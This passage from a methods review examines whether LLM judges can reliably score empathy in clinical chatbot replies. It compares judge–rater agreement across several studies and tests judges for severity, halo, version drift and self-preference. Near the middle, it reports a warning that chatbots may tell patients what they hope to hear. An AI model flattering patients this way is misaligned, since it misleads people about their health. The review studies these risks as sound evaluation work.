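| Written intensive-care scenarios (Kokita and colleagues) | Weak: one item, guided by CARE | Fair: clinicians and lay people | Fair: low for one rater, high for the average | Fair: raters scored medical validity separately, but saw competing answers together | Weak: 15 questions from three scenarios | Asked doctors and AI alike for empathy, and tested length |
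| Simulated video consultations (Nagda and colleagues) | Fair: adapted clinical items | Good: actors and observers, reported separately | Weak: the two groups reached different results | Fair: actors separated explanation from empathy | Fair: 100 scenarios, but ten doctors | Consultations of similar length |
| Real patients before an appointment (Brodeur and colleagues) | Fair: adapted clinical items | Good: the patients themselves, plus physicians | Fair: median of three physicians, who scored higher than patients | Fair: patients rated politeness high but trust low | Fair: 98 patients, no doctors for comparison | Tested in routine care |

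## Testing whether an LLM judge agrees with trained raters

Human raters scored the replies in nearly all of these comparisons with clinicians, which limits how many replies can be scored. A clinic whose chatbot answers 2,000 messages a week can't ask its nurses to rate them all. An LLM judge could rate them overnight, but the clinic first needs to know whether the judge's scores would match those of trained raters.

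### How to run the test

Before testing the LLM judge, the clinic collects perhaps 100 exchanges, including some with poor replies, and has at least three trained raters score all of them independently. The clinic then calculates how well the raters agree on each item. If they barely agree on whether a reply "shows understanding", the clinic should rewrite the item or retrain the raters, because it can't use such inconsistent scores to distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

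The judge then answers the same questions about the same exchanges, and the clinic compares its scores with the raters' item by item, because an average could hide poor agreement on a single item. The judge and the raters should also work from the same material, since a nurse who heard a patient's voice has information that a judge reading the transcript lacks.

Adjusting the judge's prompt when its scores don't match the raters' is fine on practice exchanges, but on the test set it fits the prompt to the peculiarities of these raters and exchanges, so the judge looks better than it is. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, avoided this with a judge for medical students' interviews. They tried the prompt on 15 old records, corrected it, checked it on 30 others and froze the wording before the study began.

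### A test with 200 conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of LLM judges on empathy. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, after a preprint that lists the agreement for every question. Kumar and colleagues used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one side describes a problem and a person offers support. Each dataset had its own set of questions.

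| Framework | Conversations | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers | 3, scored 1 to 5: empathy, relevance and fluency |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts with a single reply | 3, scored 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to a personal story | 9, scored 1 to 7, such as how far the reply would make the person feel understood |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats with a simulated partner who has trouble at work | 6, scored 1 to 5, such as whether the supporter encouraged the partner to say more |

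Three communication experts and three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered all 21 questions. The main results are for Gemini. Crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, had scored the same conversations.

The median quadratically weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Kappa between Gemini's scores and the median of the three experts' scores was 0.60. For crowdworkers, the preprint reports 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion, and its table of all 21 questions supports 0.33. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

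Gemini did best on encouraging elaboration (0.86), exploring the person's feelings (0.76) and emotional support (0.75). Raters can often judge these by pointing to specific words in the text, such as a question or an offer of reassurance. Gemini did worst on dismissing emotions (0.17). In one conversation, the supporter answered a complaint by saying that everybody wishes things were different. The experts thought this was dismissive because it made the person's trouble sound like everyone's. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the others took the remark as validation, encouragement or understanding.

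The failure on dismissal doesn't seem to be specific to Gemini. The preprint's supplement tests all three models with two prompt styles, and none of the six combinations got a kappa above 0.14. Dismissive replies may be rare in the data, which would lower kappa for any rater, but the experts agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.51. A clinic would want its judge to notice when a chatbot dismisses a patient's fear, so this weakness matters more than a failure on one of 21 questions might suggest.

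The single question about empathy in Empathetic Dialogues asks whether the responses showed an understanding of the person's feelings. It is the question most similar to the single items used in many comparisons of chatbots with doctors. Agreement among the experts on this question was 0.51 to 0.62, but Gemini's agreement with them was only 0.35.

The supplement also has a second set of Gemini results, apparently from the same kind of prompt, with a median agreement of 0.53 instead of 0.60. Agreement on unsolicited advice is 0.47 in this set and 0.66 in the main table. The preprint doesn't explain the difference. The medians for GPT-4o and Claude with that kind of prompt are 0.40 and 0.52, so 0.60 is the highest of the four medians.

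### Whether 0.60 is as good as an expert

The medians of 0.58 and 0.60 are close but measure different things. The 0.58 is for agreement between two individual experts, and the 0.60 is for agreement between Gemini and the median of three experts. The three experts' errors partly cancel in their median, so any competent rater should agree with it more closely than with a single expert.

Suppose a fourth expert joins the study and agrees with each of the others at 0.58. If we treat kappa as a correlation and give each expert's scores a variance of 1, then 0.58 of that variance is common to all the experts and 0.42 is peculiar to each one. Averaging three experts leaves the common part at 0.58 but cuts the peculiar part to 0.42 ÷ 3, or 0.14. The average therefore has a variance of 0.72, and the fourth expert's correlation with it is:

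0.58 ÷ √(1 × 0.72) = 0.68

A median of three scores cancels slightly less error than an average, which lowers the expected figure to about 0.66. Gemini's 0.60 is therefore a little worse than we would expect from a fourth expert.

The calculation assumes that the experts are equally strict, use the scale equally widely, agree equally well in every pair and make unrelated errors. None of this is exactly true. For EPITOME's "interpretations", for example, one pair of experts agreed at 0.26 and another at 0.62. A median over 21 questions also mixes easy questions with hard ones. It is more useful to repeat the calculation for each question, replacing 0.58 with the average agreement of the three pairs. The table covers nine of the 21 questions.

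| Question | Experts with each other | Expected of a fourth expert | Gemini | Crowdworkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional support | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
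| Would feel understood | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Empathy (single question) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Across the 21 questions, Gemini beats the expected fourth expert on six, equals it on one and falls short on 14, mostly by small margins. Each kappa comes from only 50 conversations, so a value of 0.60 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.75. The gap for dismissing emotions is one of the few too large to explain by chance.

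An LLM judge can agree with the experts' median rating better than a fourth expert would, because the fourth expert's ratings would contain errors of their own. If experts agree with each other at 0.58, a fourth expert would reach 0.66 against the median, while a judge that reproduced the experts' common view without error would reach about 0.87.

Anyone with the raw scores can avoid the assumptions by setting one expert aside, comparing both that expert and the judge with the average of the other two, and repeating this for each expert. Kumar and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could run this check.

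### How far the experts are a standard

Three of the study's authors served as the experts. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They received a brief overview of each framework and then answered the same questions as the crowdworkers. Coders in communication research usually practise together until they agree well enough, and trained coders using another scheme for scoring supportive conversations have reached 0.73 on a similar statistic. If these experts had agreed that well, the expected figure for a fourth expert would have been about 0.8. Better training would also have made the experts' ratings more consistent, so Gemini's agreement with them might have risen too. Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound.

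Gemini received more guidance than the experts did. Its prompt included several pages of advice on empathic communication, with examples of weak replies and better ones, and three expert-scored conversations from each dataset. One weak reply opens with nearly the same words as a conversation in the Lend an Ear data, so the prompt may have included guidance on scenarios that Gemini later scored. A clinic can give its judge similar examples, but it shouldn't expect the same agreement if it only tells the judge to rate empathy.

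The 21 questions also overlap too much to count as 21 separate tests. Kumar and colleagues checked how well the experts' scores on each question could be predicted from their scores on the other questions in the same framework. The variance inflation factor was above 10 for all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy, which means that the other questions accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance in scores on each of these. Six of the Perceived Empathy questions ask whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen, so a judge's agreement with the experts on all six should probably count as one result.

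For those six questions, the storytellers had also rated how the replies made them feel. Their ratings agreed with the crowdworkers' at a median weighted kappa of 0.33 and with the experts' at only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the storytellers and the crowdworkers rated generously, which would make their scores similar even if they had noticed different things. The storytellers mostly used 5, 6 and 7 on the seven-point scale. Weighted kappa falls when raters differ in generosity as well as when they rank the replies differently, so a correlation would help to show whether the experts had at least ranked the replies as the storytellers did.

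If trained raters and patients disagreed about which replies are empathic, a judge that imitates the raters would reproduce a professional standard that patients don't share. A clinic could still want such a judge, for instance to catch replies that patients like but that leave out something important. But the judge's scores would be poor evidence that patients feel understood.

The test also did not include any chatbot replies, because people had written all the supporters' messages. People who try to help often give unwanted advice or talk about themselves, and the Lend an Ear questions cover both. Chatbots are more likely to agree too readily. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the study's authors, warns that an LLM may avoid a hard truth by telling people they did everything right or treating their feelings as facts.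 None of the 21 questions covers this. A judge could pass the test and still give top marks to a chatbot that tells a patient what she hopes to hear, that her symptoms are nothing to worry about.

### Why F1 scores mislead

Many studies of LLM judges report an F1 score instead of kappa. Suppose the judge has to find the warm replies. Precision is the share of the replies it calls warm that the experts also call warm, and recall is the share of the experts' warm replies that it finds. F1 combines them:

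F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 suits tasks with a known right answer, such as detecting spam email. It works badly for empathy ratings, where the experts' scores are uncertain and near misses are common.

A judge can get a high F1 even if it can't tell warm replies from cold ones. If experts call 95 of 100 replies warm and the judge calls all 100 warm, its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for warm replies is 0.97. Its kappa is 0, because it agrees with the experts no more often than chance would predict. This could realistically happen with a polite chatbot, since most of its replies would be warm.

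F1 can also be very low when agreement is good. If experts score five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, the judge is never more than a point off and never ranks a worse reply above a better one. Weighted kappa is 0.80. But F1 averaged over the five possible scores is only 0.13, because just the last score matches exactly and F1 penalizes a one-point miss as much as a larger one.

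Researchers sometimes deal with this by cutting the scale in two, but the result then depends on where they cut. In the example, F1 is 0.89 if "empathic" means a rating of 2 or more and 0.67 if it means a rating of 5. Kumar and colleagues found much larger differences in real data. When they compared crowdworkers with one of the experts on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 was 0.16 on the full seven-point scale. After they cut the scale in two, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 depending on the cut.

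Longer scales also produce lower F1 scores because exact matches are harder to get. The experts' own average F1 was 64 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, but their average kappa was higher on Perceived Empathy (0.60 against 0.46). Choosing between the two frameworks by F1 would therefore favor EPITOME, even though experts agreed less on it as measured by kappa.

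### Ranking chatbots and scoring single replies

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on replies from chatbots. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 messages about mental health, each with one reply from the original counselling data and nine from different LLMs. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including empathy, guidance and safety. This produced 70,000 scores from the experts and 70,000 from each judge. The analysis excluded scores that judges gave to their own model's replies, to prevent favouritism.

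For each judge, the researchers calculated intraclass correlations for both consistency (here, the order of the chatbots) and absolute agreement. The results for empathy were:

| Judge | Consistency (95% confidence interval) | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.47 | +0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48 to 0.95) | 0.50 | +0.58 |
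| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.38 | +0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.29 | +0.82 |

All four judges gave higher empathy scores than the experts did. The experts' averages were already near the top of the scale, at about 4, and the judges' were between 4.6 and 4.8. In one example conversation from the article, a person describes constant worry and a poor body image. The human rating for empathy was 3 for seven of the ten replies, while GPT-4o gave nine of the ten a 5.

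Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all 1,000 conversations and then compared the nine averages, so the high consistency figures don't apply to single replies. Averaging over that many conversations removes most of the noise. The figures therefore suggest that a judge can put chatbots in roughly the right order, though even this is uncertain with only nine chatbots. For guidance (whether the reply offers clear next steps), consistency was similar, at 0.85 to 0.95, but the intervals were mostly narrower.

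The study's mean squared errors are more informative about single replies. GPT-4o's was 1.39 for empathy. Scoring 0.82 points too high on average accounts for 0.67 of that (0.82 squared), and the remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85 points. A clinic could subtract 0.82 from every score to correct the average, but the scores of individual replies would still often be off by nearly a point on a five-point scale.

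Some of that error comes from the experts. Badawi and colleagues report that each conversation took 5 to 10 minutes and the whole task about 80 to 170 hours, which suggests that only one expert read each conversation. If so, the study couldn't measure how closely two experts would have agreed, and we can't tell whether a second psychiatrist would have had an error smaller than 0.85.

Asking the judge to compare replies can help avoid the problem of inflated scores, because a judge that gives two replies a 5 may still be able to pick the more empathic one. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, EMRank, in which a language model chooses between two replies to the same patient. The model compares them using three prompts, which contain no examples, one example and several examples, and the majority decides. Luo and colleagues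 report that majority voting matched human judgements better than any single prompt, though agreement remained moderate.

EMRank must choose a winner, even when people would see no difference between two replies. Luo and colleagues therefore developed a version that can also answer that both replies are equally empathic, for a study of doctors' messages to patients after prostate surgery. An LLM edited the messages to sound more empathic, and many edits were small enough that a tie was a sensible answer.

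The clinic can test a pairwise judge the same way as one that gives scores. Several trained raters choose between the same pairs, and the clinic calculates their agreement with each other before checking the judge's agreement with them. However, a choice between two replies shows only which is better, so a chatbot could win 80 percent of its comparisons with hurried doctors and still not be good enough for a frightened patient. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, as 20 replies to the same message make 190 pairs.

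### Judges compared with trained students

Psychotherapy transcripts are a harder test, because much of what a therapist says is neither warm nor cold. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, used GPT-4o-mini to score therapists on the three parts of EPITOME and on reflection, which is restating or building on what the client said. They checked each of the four measures on 50 utterances that three students had also scored. The students were studying psychology or had taken courses in it, and they attended a training workshop where they practiced rating and discussed their ratings.

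| Part of empathy | Students with each other | GPT-4o-mini with students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reactions | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Interpretations | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Explorations | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Reflection | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Chen and colleagues call these intraclass correlations "good" to "excellent". On Koo and Li's stricter scale, the model's four figures are moderate, though the one for interpretations borders on good. All the figures in the table are for averages of several ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the students' figures correspond to between 0.37 and 0.61 for a single student, so the model was imitating a panel whose members often disagreed. If the model's figures combine two scores, its own and the students' average, they correspond to between 0.43 and 0.60 for a single score.

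The sample may slightly inflate all the agreement figures. Chen and colleagues chose utterances so that each level of the scale was well represented, and more variety in the scores raises an intraclass correlation. Agreement could be lower in an ordinary session, where long stretches contain no expression of empathy. However, the researchers had refined the empathy prompts on separate data, so the model's scores don't benefit from tuning on the test set.

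In June 2026, Chen and colleagues ran five newer models with the same prompts, and all five agreed with the raters more closely than GPT-4o-mini had. Average agreement on the three EPITOME parts was 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini and ranged from 0.77 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 0.84 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) for the newer models. With so few utterances, the differences among the newer models could easily be chance. Kumar's figures come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they may understate what current judges can do. Chen and colleagues caution that their raters were trained students, not clinicians, so the results do not show agreement with expert clinical judgement.

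Across this study and Kumar's, human agreement on EPITOME was highest for Explorations, among both students and experts, presumably because a question is easy to recognise. Explorations is a good candidate for a clinic that wants to start with one item it can trust an LLM judge to score.

### Judges in medical examinations

Medical schools have begun to test LLMs as examiners, with weaker results. Gao and colleagues had 92 students in Beijing interview a virtual patient by voice. DeepSeek-V3 and a faculty member each scored the interviews, giving up to 50 points for gathering information and 50 for communication. *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 40 transcripts of OSCE-style interviews by Japanese residents. The models and two educators scored six areas from 1 to 6, and the educators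 then agreed on a consensus score. The table gives the intraclass correlations for communication, all for absolute agreement between single scores.

| Judge | Rubric for communication | Human raters with each other | Judge with humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Gao and colleagues) | Ten criteria, 50 points | Unknown: one rater per student | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (Hirosawa and colleagues) | One six-point scale | 0.13 | 0.08 |
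| Gemini 3.0 Pro (Hirosawa and colleagues) | One six-point scale | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Both rubrics measure more than empathy. Gao's ten criteria include clinical reasoning and summarising as well as humanistic care. Hirosawa's scale mostly measures how much supervision the resident would need, and a model may well apply "can perform independently" differently from someone who supervises residents every day.

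In Beijing, DeepSeek did better on information gathering (ICC 0.54) than on communication. The information-gathering part of the form had about 40 checklist items, such as whether the student asked a particular question. The communication scores also varied little. Half the students received between 47 and 49 points from the faculty, so the judge had almost no ranking to reproduce. In 95 percent of cases, the faculty's score should lie between about 2 points below DeepSeek's and 4 points above it. DeepSeek's scores were close to the faculty's but of little use for telling students apart.

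The faculty scores were also an uncertain standard. Ten faculty members took part after a brief orientation but no calibration, and only one rated each student. Differences between raters accounted for 52 percent of the variance in communication scores that the statistical model left unexplained, compared with 23 percent for information gathering. DeepSeek's scores couldn't reflect how lenient each student's examiner was. The faculty had also supervised the spoken interviews, while DeepSeek worked from speech-recognition transcripts, so some of the disagreement may come from tone of voice or transcription errors.

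Hirosawa and colleagues removed that difference by giving the educators the same anonymised transcripts as the models. They also kept the educators' original scores, which show how little the two agreed before they discussed the scores and reached a consensus. They had given the same communication score to only 5 percent of the transcripts, and their scores differed by 1.4 points on average. One educator generally gave higher scores than the other.

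The fourth-expert calculation also helps here, with two raters instead of three. If educators agree with each other at 0.13, a third educator should agree with the average of two at about 0.17. Gemini's 0.24 is higher and GPT-5.2's 0.08 is lower, though with 40 transcripts neither difference means much. Hirosawa and colleagues rightly conclude that the models should not serve as standalone evaluators under the conditions they tested, but the same standard would also rule out using a single educator.

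Both models were also much stricter than the consensus, which lowers absolute agreement even when the transcripts are ranked similarly. For the overall score across all six areas, Gemini's ICC with the consensus was 0.22, but its rank correlation was 0.62. Each model scored each transcript once, with a general instruction and no scored examples, whereas Kumar and colleagues gave their judge both guidance and examples. A medical school that wanted to try again should first have its educators practise scoring shared transcripts until they agree on what merits a 5.

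## Testing an LLM judge for severity, halo, drift and bias

Gemini ranked the Japanese residents' interviews much as the educators did, but gave them much lower scores. Correlation can't reveal that kind of error, because it stays the same if a judge takes a point off every score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that correlations between LLM judges and experts in 13 studies ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Open-ended counselling was among the tasks with the lowest correlations. A clinic could choose the judge with the highest correlation and still get scores that are too harsh, that repeat one overall impression under several headings, or that jump when the company behind the judge updates it.

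### Severity

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 LLM judges the way psychologists test human examiners, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All but one also scored 1,400 English essays. The table shows results for five of the judges on the Portuguese essays.

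| Judge | Average score minus human score | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the most severe judge differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000, or almost 0.9 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet all 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which scored the essays 147 points too low.

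Trained human raters differ much less than the judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters of each set differed by about 1 percent of the scale on average, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. Eleven judges will span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from unknown raters on websites that correct practice essays, so the evidence that Opus 4.6 is too severe is weaker than the evidence that it is more severe than Llama.

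These were essays, so applying the results to empathy is an inference. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *The Biased Oracle*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each write 156 short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient a diagnosis. Both models then scored all 312 speeches from 1 to 3 for affective and cognitive empathy. For affective empathy, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.51 and Claude 2.21, a gap of 15 percent of the scale. The two judges also ranked the speeches differently, with affective scores that correlated at 0.46 for Claude's speeches and 0.28 for GPT-4o's.

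The direction of the error can also change with the task. Nearly all the essay judges were too severe, while the four judges that Badawi and colleagues tested on mental health replies were too generous. A correction based on the essays would have inflated the mental health scores further.

To measure severity, the clinic has its trained raters and the judge score the same replies, then subtracts one average from the other. It should repeat this for weak, middling and strong replies, because the error may not be constant. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a small Japanese model an average of 2.47 out of 5 for general empathy, while crowdworkers gave it 3.27. But it gave OpenAI's o3-pro an average of 5, so it can't have been too severe there. Adding 0.8 to every score would correct the first model's average but raise o3-pro's to 5.8, above the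 maximum of 5. Nearly every o3-pro dialogue got the maximum score, so the scores couldn't separate its better dialogues from its worse ones, and o3-pro was the only model for which the judge's scores didn't correlate with people's.

Sorting replies by quality can make a judge seem too harsh on strong replies when it isn't, because a reply that one rater gave a 5 partly by luck will probably get a lower score from any other rater. Sunkavalli avoided this by sorting the English essays by one person's scores and measuring the judges against the other person's. On two of the four essay sets, the judges still scored weak essays more leniently than strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite.

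### When the judges barely differ

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found almost no difference in severity among LLM judges. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2 percent. Two models that cost more, added as a check, gave nearly the same marks.

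The contrast with the essay audit comes partly from the design. Lin's main comparison had two models instead of 12, and most of the answers were good, so the judges had less to disagree about. But Lin also had the judges grade the same answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance, and that test suggests the guidance mattered more than either of these differences.

| What the judges received | ICC for a single judge |
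| --- | --- |
| Official answer, with criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The criteria made no measurable difference once the judges had the official answer. Without that answer, scores rose by 7 percent of full marks and the judges agreed less with each other. They could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics problem and a civics question that they could solve without it. On questions that they could only check against the official answer, the differences between scores shrank by about two thirds.

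An empathy rubric has criteria and levels but no official answer for, say, how to reply to a woman who has found a lump. Lin's experiment didn't isolate that combination. The judges in Sunkavalli's audit marked essays with five official criteria and no right answer, and they differed widely. In Lin's experiment, the six sets of essays received almost the same marks whatever guidance the judges had. With no human markers, Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

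Before anyone scores the replies, the clinic's raters could agree on a partial answer key for each message, listing what a good reply has to respond to, such as the lost sleep, the fear about her mother's illness and the wait until Thursday. This might make a judge's scores steadier, as the official answers did, but the clinic would have to test that.

### Halo

The audit also measured halo by checking whether a judge's scores for separate qualities rise and fall together more than a Rasch model predicts. The judges showed less halo than people when both scored the English essays on the same traits. Sunkavalli's first comparison had suggested the opposite, with an average correlation between residuals of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the people, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones, on different qualities.

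| Essay set | LLM judges, median and range | The two human raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most of the two. The audit therefore gives no credible evidence that LLM judges have more halo than trained raters. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the second comparison came after the first result was known.

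The human raters' halo figures rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model also included the judges' scores. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable, so the clinic should analyze its judge and raters together. It can also repeat the experiment with the clear and confusing versions of the breast-lump reply. This is easier with an LLM judge than with people, because a judge that scores each version in a separate call doesn't have the other in its context.

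### Version changes and repeated calls

Human examiners drift gradually as they tire or forget their training, but an LLM judge can change suddenly when a company replaces one version with another. The audit included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Change | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
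| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes in how the platform runs a model may account for some of the shifts.

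Suppose the clinic scores its chatbot every month and switches its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A 133-point shift would be about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and the clinic could conclude that its chatbot had become colder even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

A judge can also give the same reply different scores on the same day, because language models generate text with some randomness. Researchers often call the judge several times and average the scores. The audit's variances show how little this achieves. Real differences between the essays had a variance of 14,552. Differences that belonged to the judge, including its severity and its reactions to particular essays, had a variance of 7,764, and variation between repeated calls only 1,877. By the logic of a decision study, three calls to one judge give a reliability of:

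14,552 ÷ (14,552 + 7,764 + 1,877/3) = 0.63

One call to each of three judges gives:

14,552 ÷ (14,552 + 7,764/3 + 1,877/3) = 0.82

A single call gives 0.60, and unlimited calls to the same judge would raise that only to 0.65. These figures describe how well a score would match those of other LLM judges, not people's. Measured against human scores, the best judge made smaller errors than a second trained rater on only one of the four English essay sets. Repeated calls make a judge's score more stable but not more accurate. The clinic can also remove much of the variation between calls, without extra calls, by setting the judge's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero.

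### Self-preference

A judge may favour replies written by the same model. Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4o overrated its own affective empathy and Claude underrated its own, but their four averages support a simpler explanation.

| | GPT-4o as judge | Claude as judge | Difference between judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's speeches | 2.68 | 2.34 | 0.34 |
| Claude's speeches | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.26 |

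Both judges scored GPT-4o's speeches higher, by 0.33 and 0.26 points, but those speeches may have been warmer. GPT-4o was also the more lenient judge of both sets. After allowing for the difference between the speeches and for GPT-4o's leniency, about 0.08 points remain for self-preference, and the design can't show which judge they belong to. A clinic that only compared each judge's scores for its own model's text with its scores for the other's would have concluded that GPT-4o favored its own text and the other judge favored its rival's.

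A better test takes a single reply and compares how the model that wrote it judges it with how other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers from first to eighth. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers were among the weakest. Differences in severity can't explain this, because the measure uses ranks. The advantage was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when each model played the doctor in 200 simulated-patient scenarios.

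The rubric covered accuracy, usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness, but not empathy. Complaint handling may be a closer match, since the agent has to deal with an upset customer. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), every judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

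*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind scoring. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's sets without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average score. But the advantage was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

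The results are compatible if self-preference comes mainly from wording. The story elements were worded identically whichever model chose them, whereas the medical judges read full answers in each model's own style. Empathic replies depend heavily on wording, so they are probably closer to the medical case. One precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the chatbot's. A different model from the same company may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured other models from their own family.

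### Labels and the patient's background

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that each set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had chosen it. The same set scored 0.43 points higher out of 7 when it was labelled as the judge's own. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

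Human readers in Ruben and colleagues' study also saw more empathy in a reply when they thought a physician had written it. With an LLM judge, the clinic can remove the author's name. The risk of bias is greatest when a chatbot scores and revises its own drafts, because the prompt then identifies the judge as their author. Naming the model may matter less than describing the draft as the judge's "own". When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

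The description of the patient can also affect an empathy score. In Yao and colleagues' study, speeches to patients with a medical degree scored lower for affective empathy than speeches to patients with a high school education or less. The gap was significant in three of the four combinations of writer and judge, at 0.30 to 0.50 points. However, the models wrote a separate speech for each patient, so the speeches to patients with a medical degree may really have been colder.

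The age results more clearly reflect the judge. GPT-4o gave higher affective scores to speeches for children and older people than to those for people in between, whichever model wrote them. Claude's scores for the same speeches showed no significant difference by age. A researcher asking whether a chatbot treats age groups equally would therefore get a different answer from each judge.

Yao and colleagues also had four members of their team rate some of GPT-4o's speeches, and they found the speeches to African women less affectively empathic than those to European women (P = 0.029). The two LLM judges' scores differed in the same direction, but not significantly (P = 0.138 and 0.075). The researchers conclude that the judges missed the difference. However, because the judges' scores pointed the same way and each group had only about ten speeches, this is weak evidence that the judges are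 less sensitive than people.

The clinic can test for this bias by keeping the reply fixed and changing only the patient. If the reply about the lump scores lower when the message comes from a retired surgeon than from a shop assistant, the score depends on something other than the reply's text. Raters should check the pairs first, because a reply that suits one patient may sound condescending to another.

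### Length and the wording of the rubric

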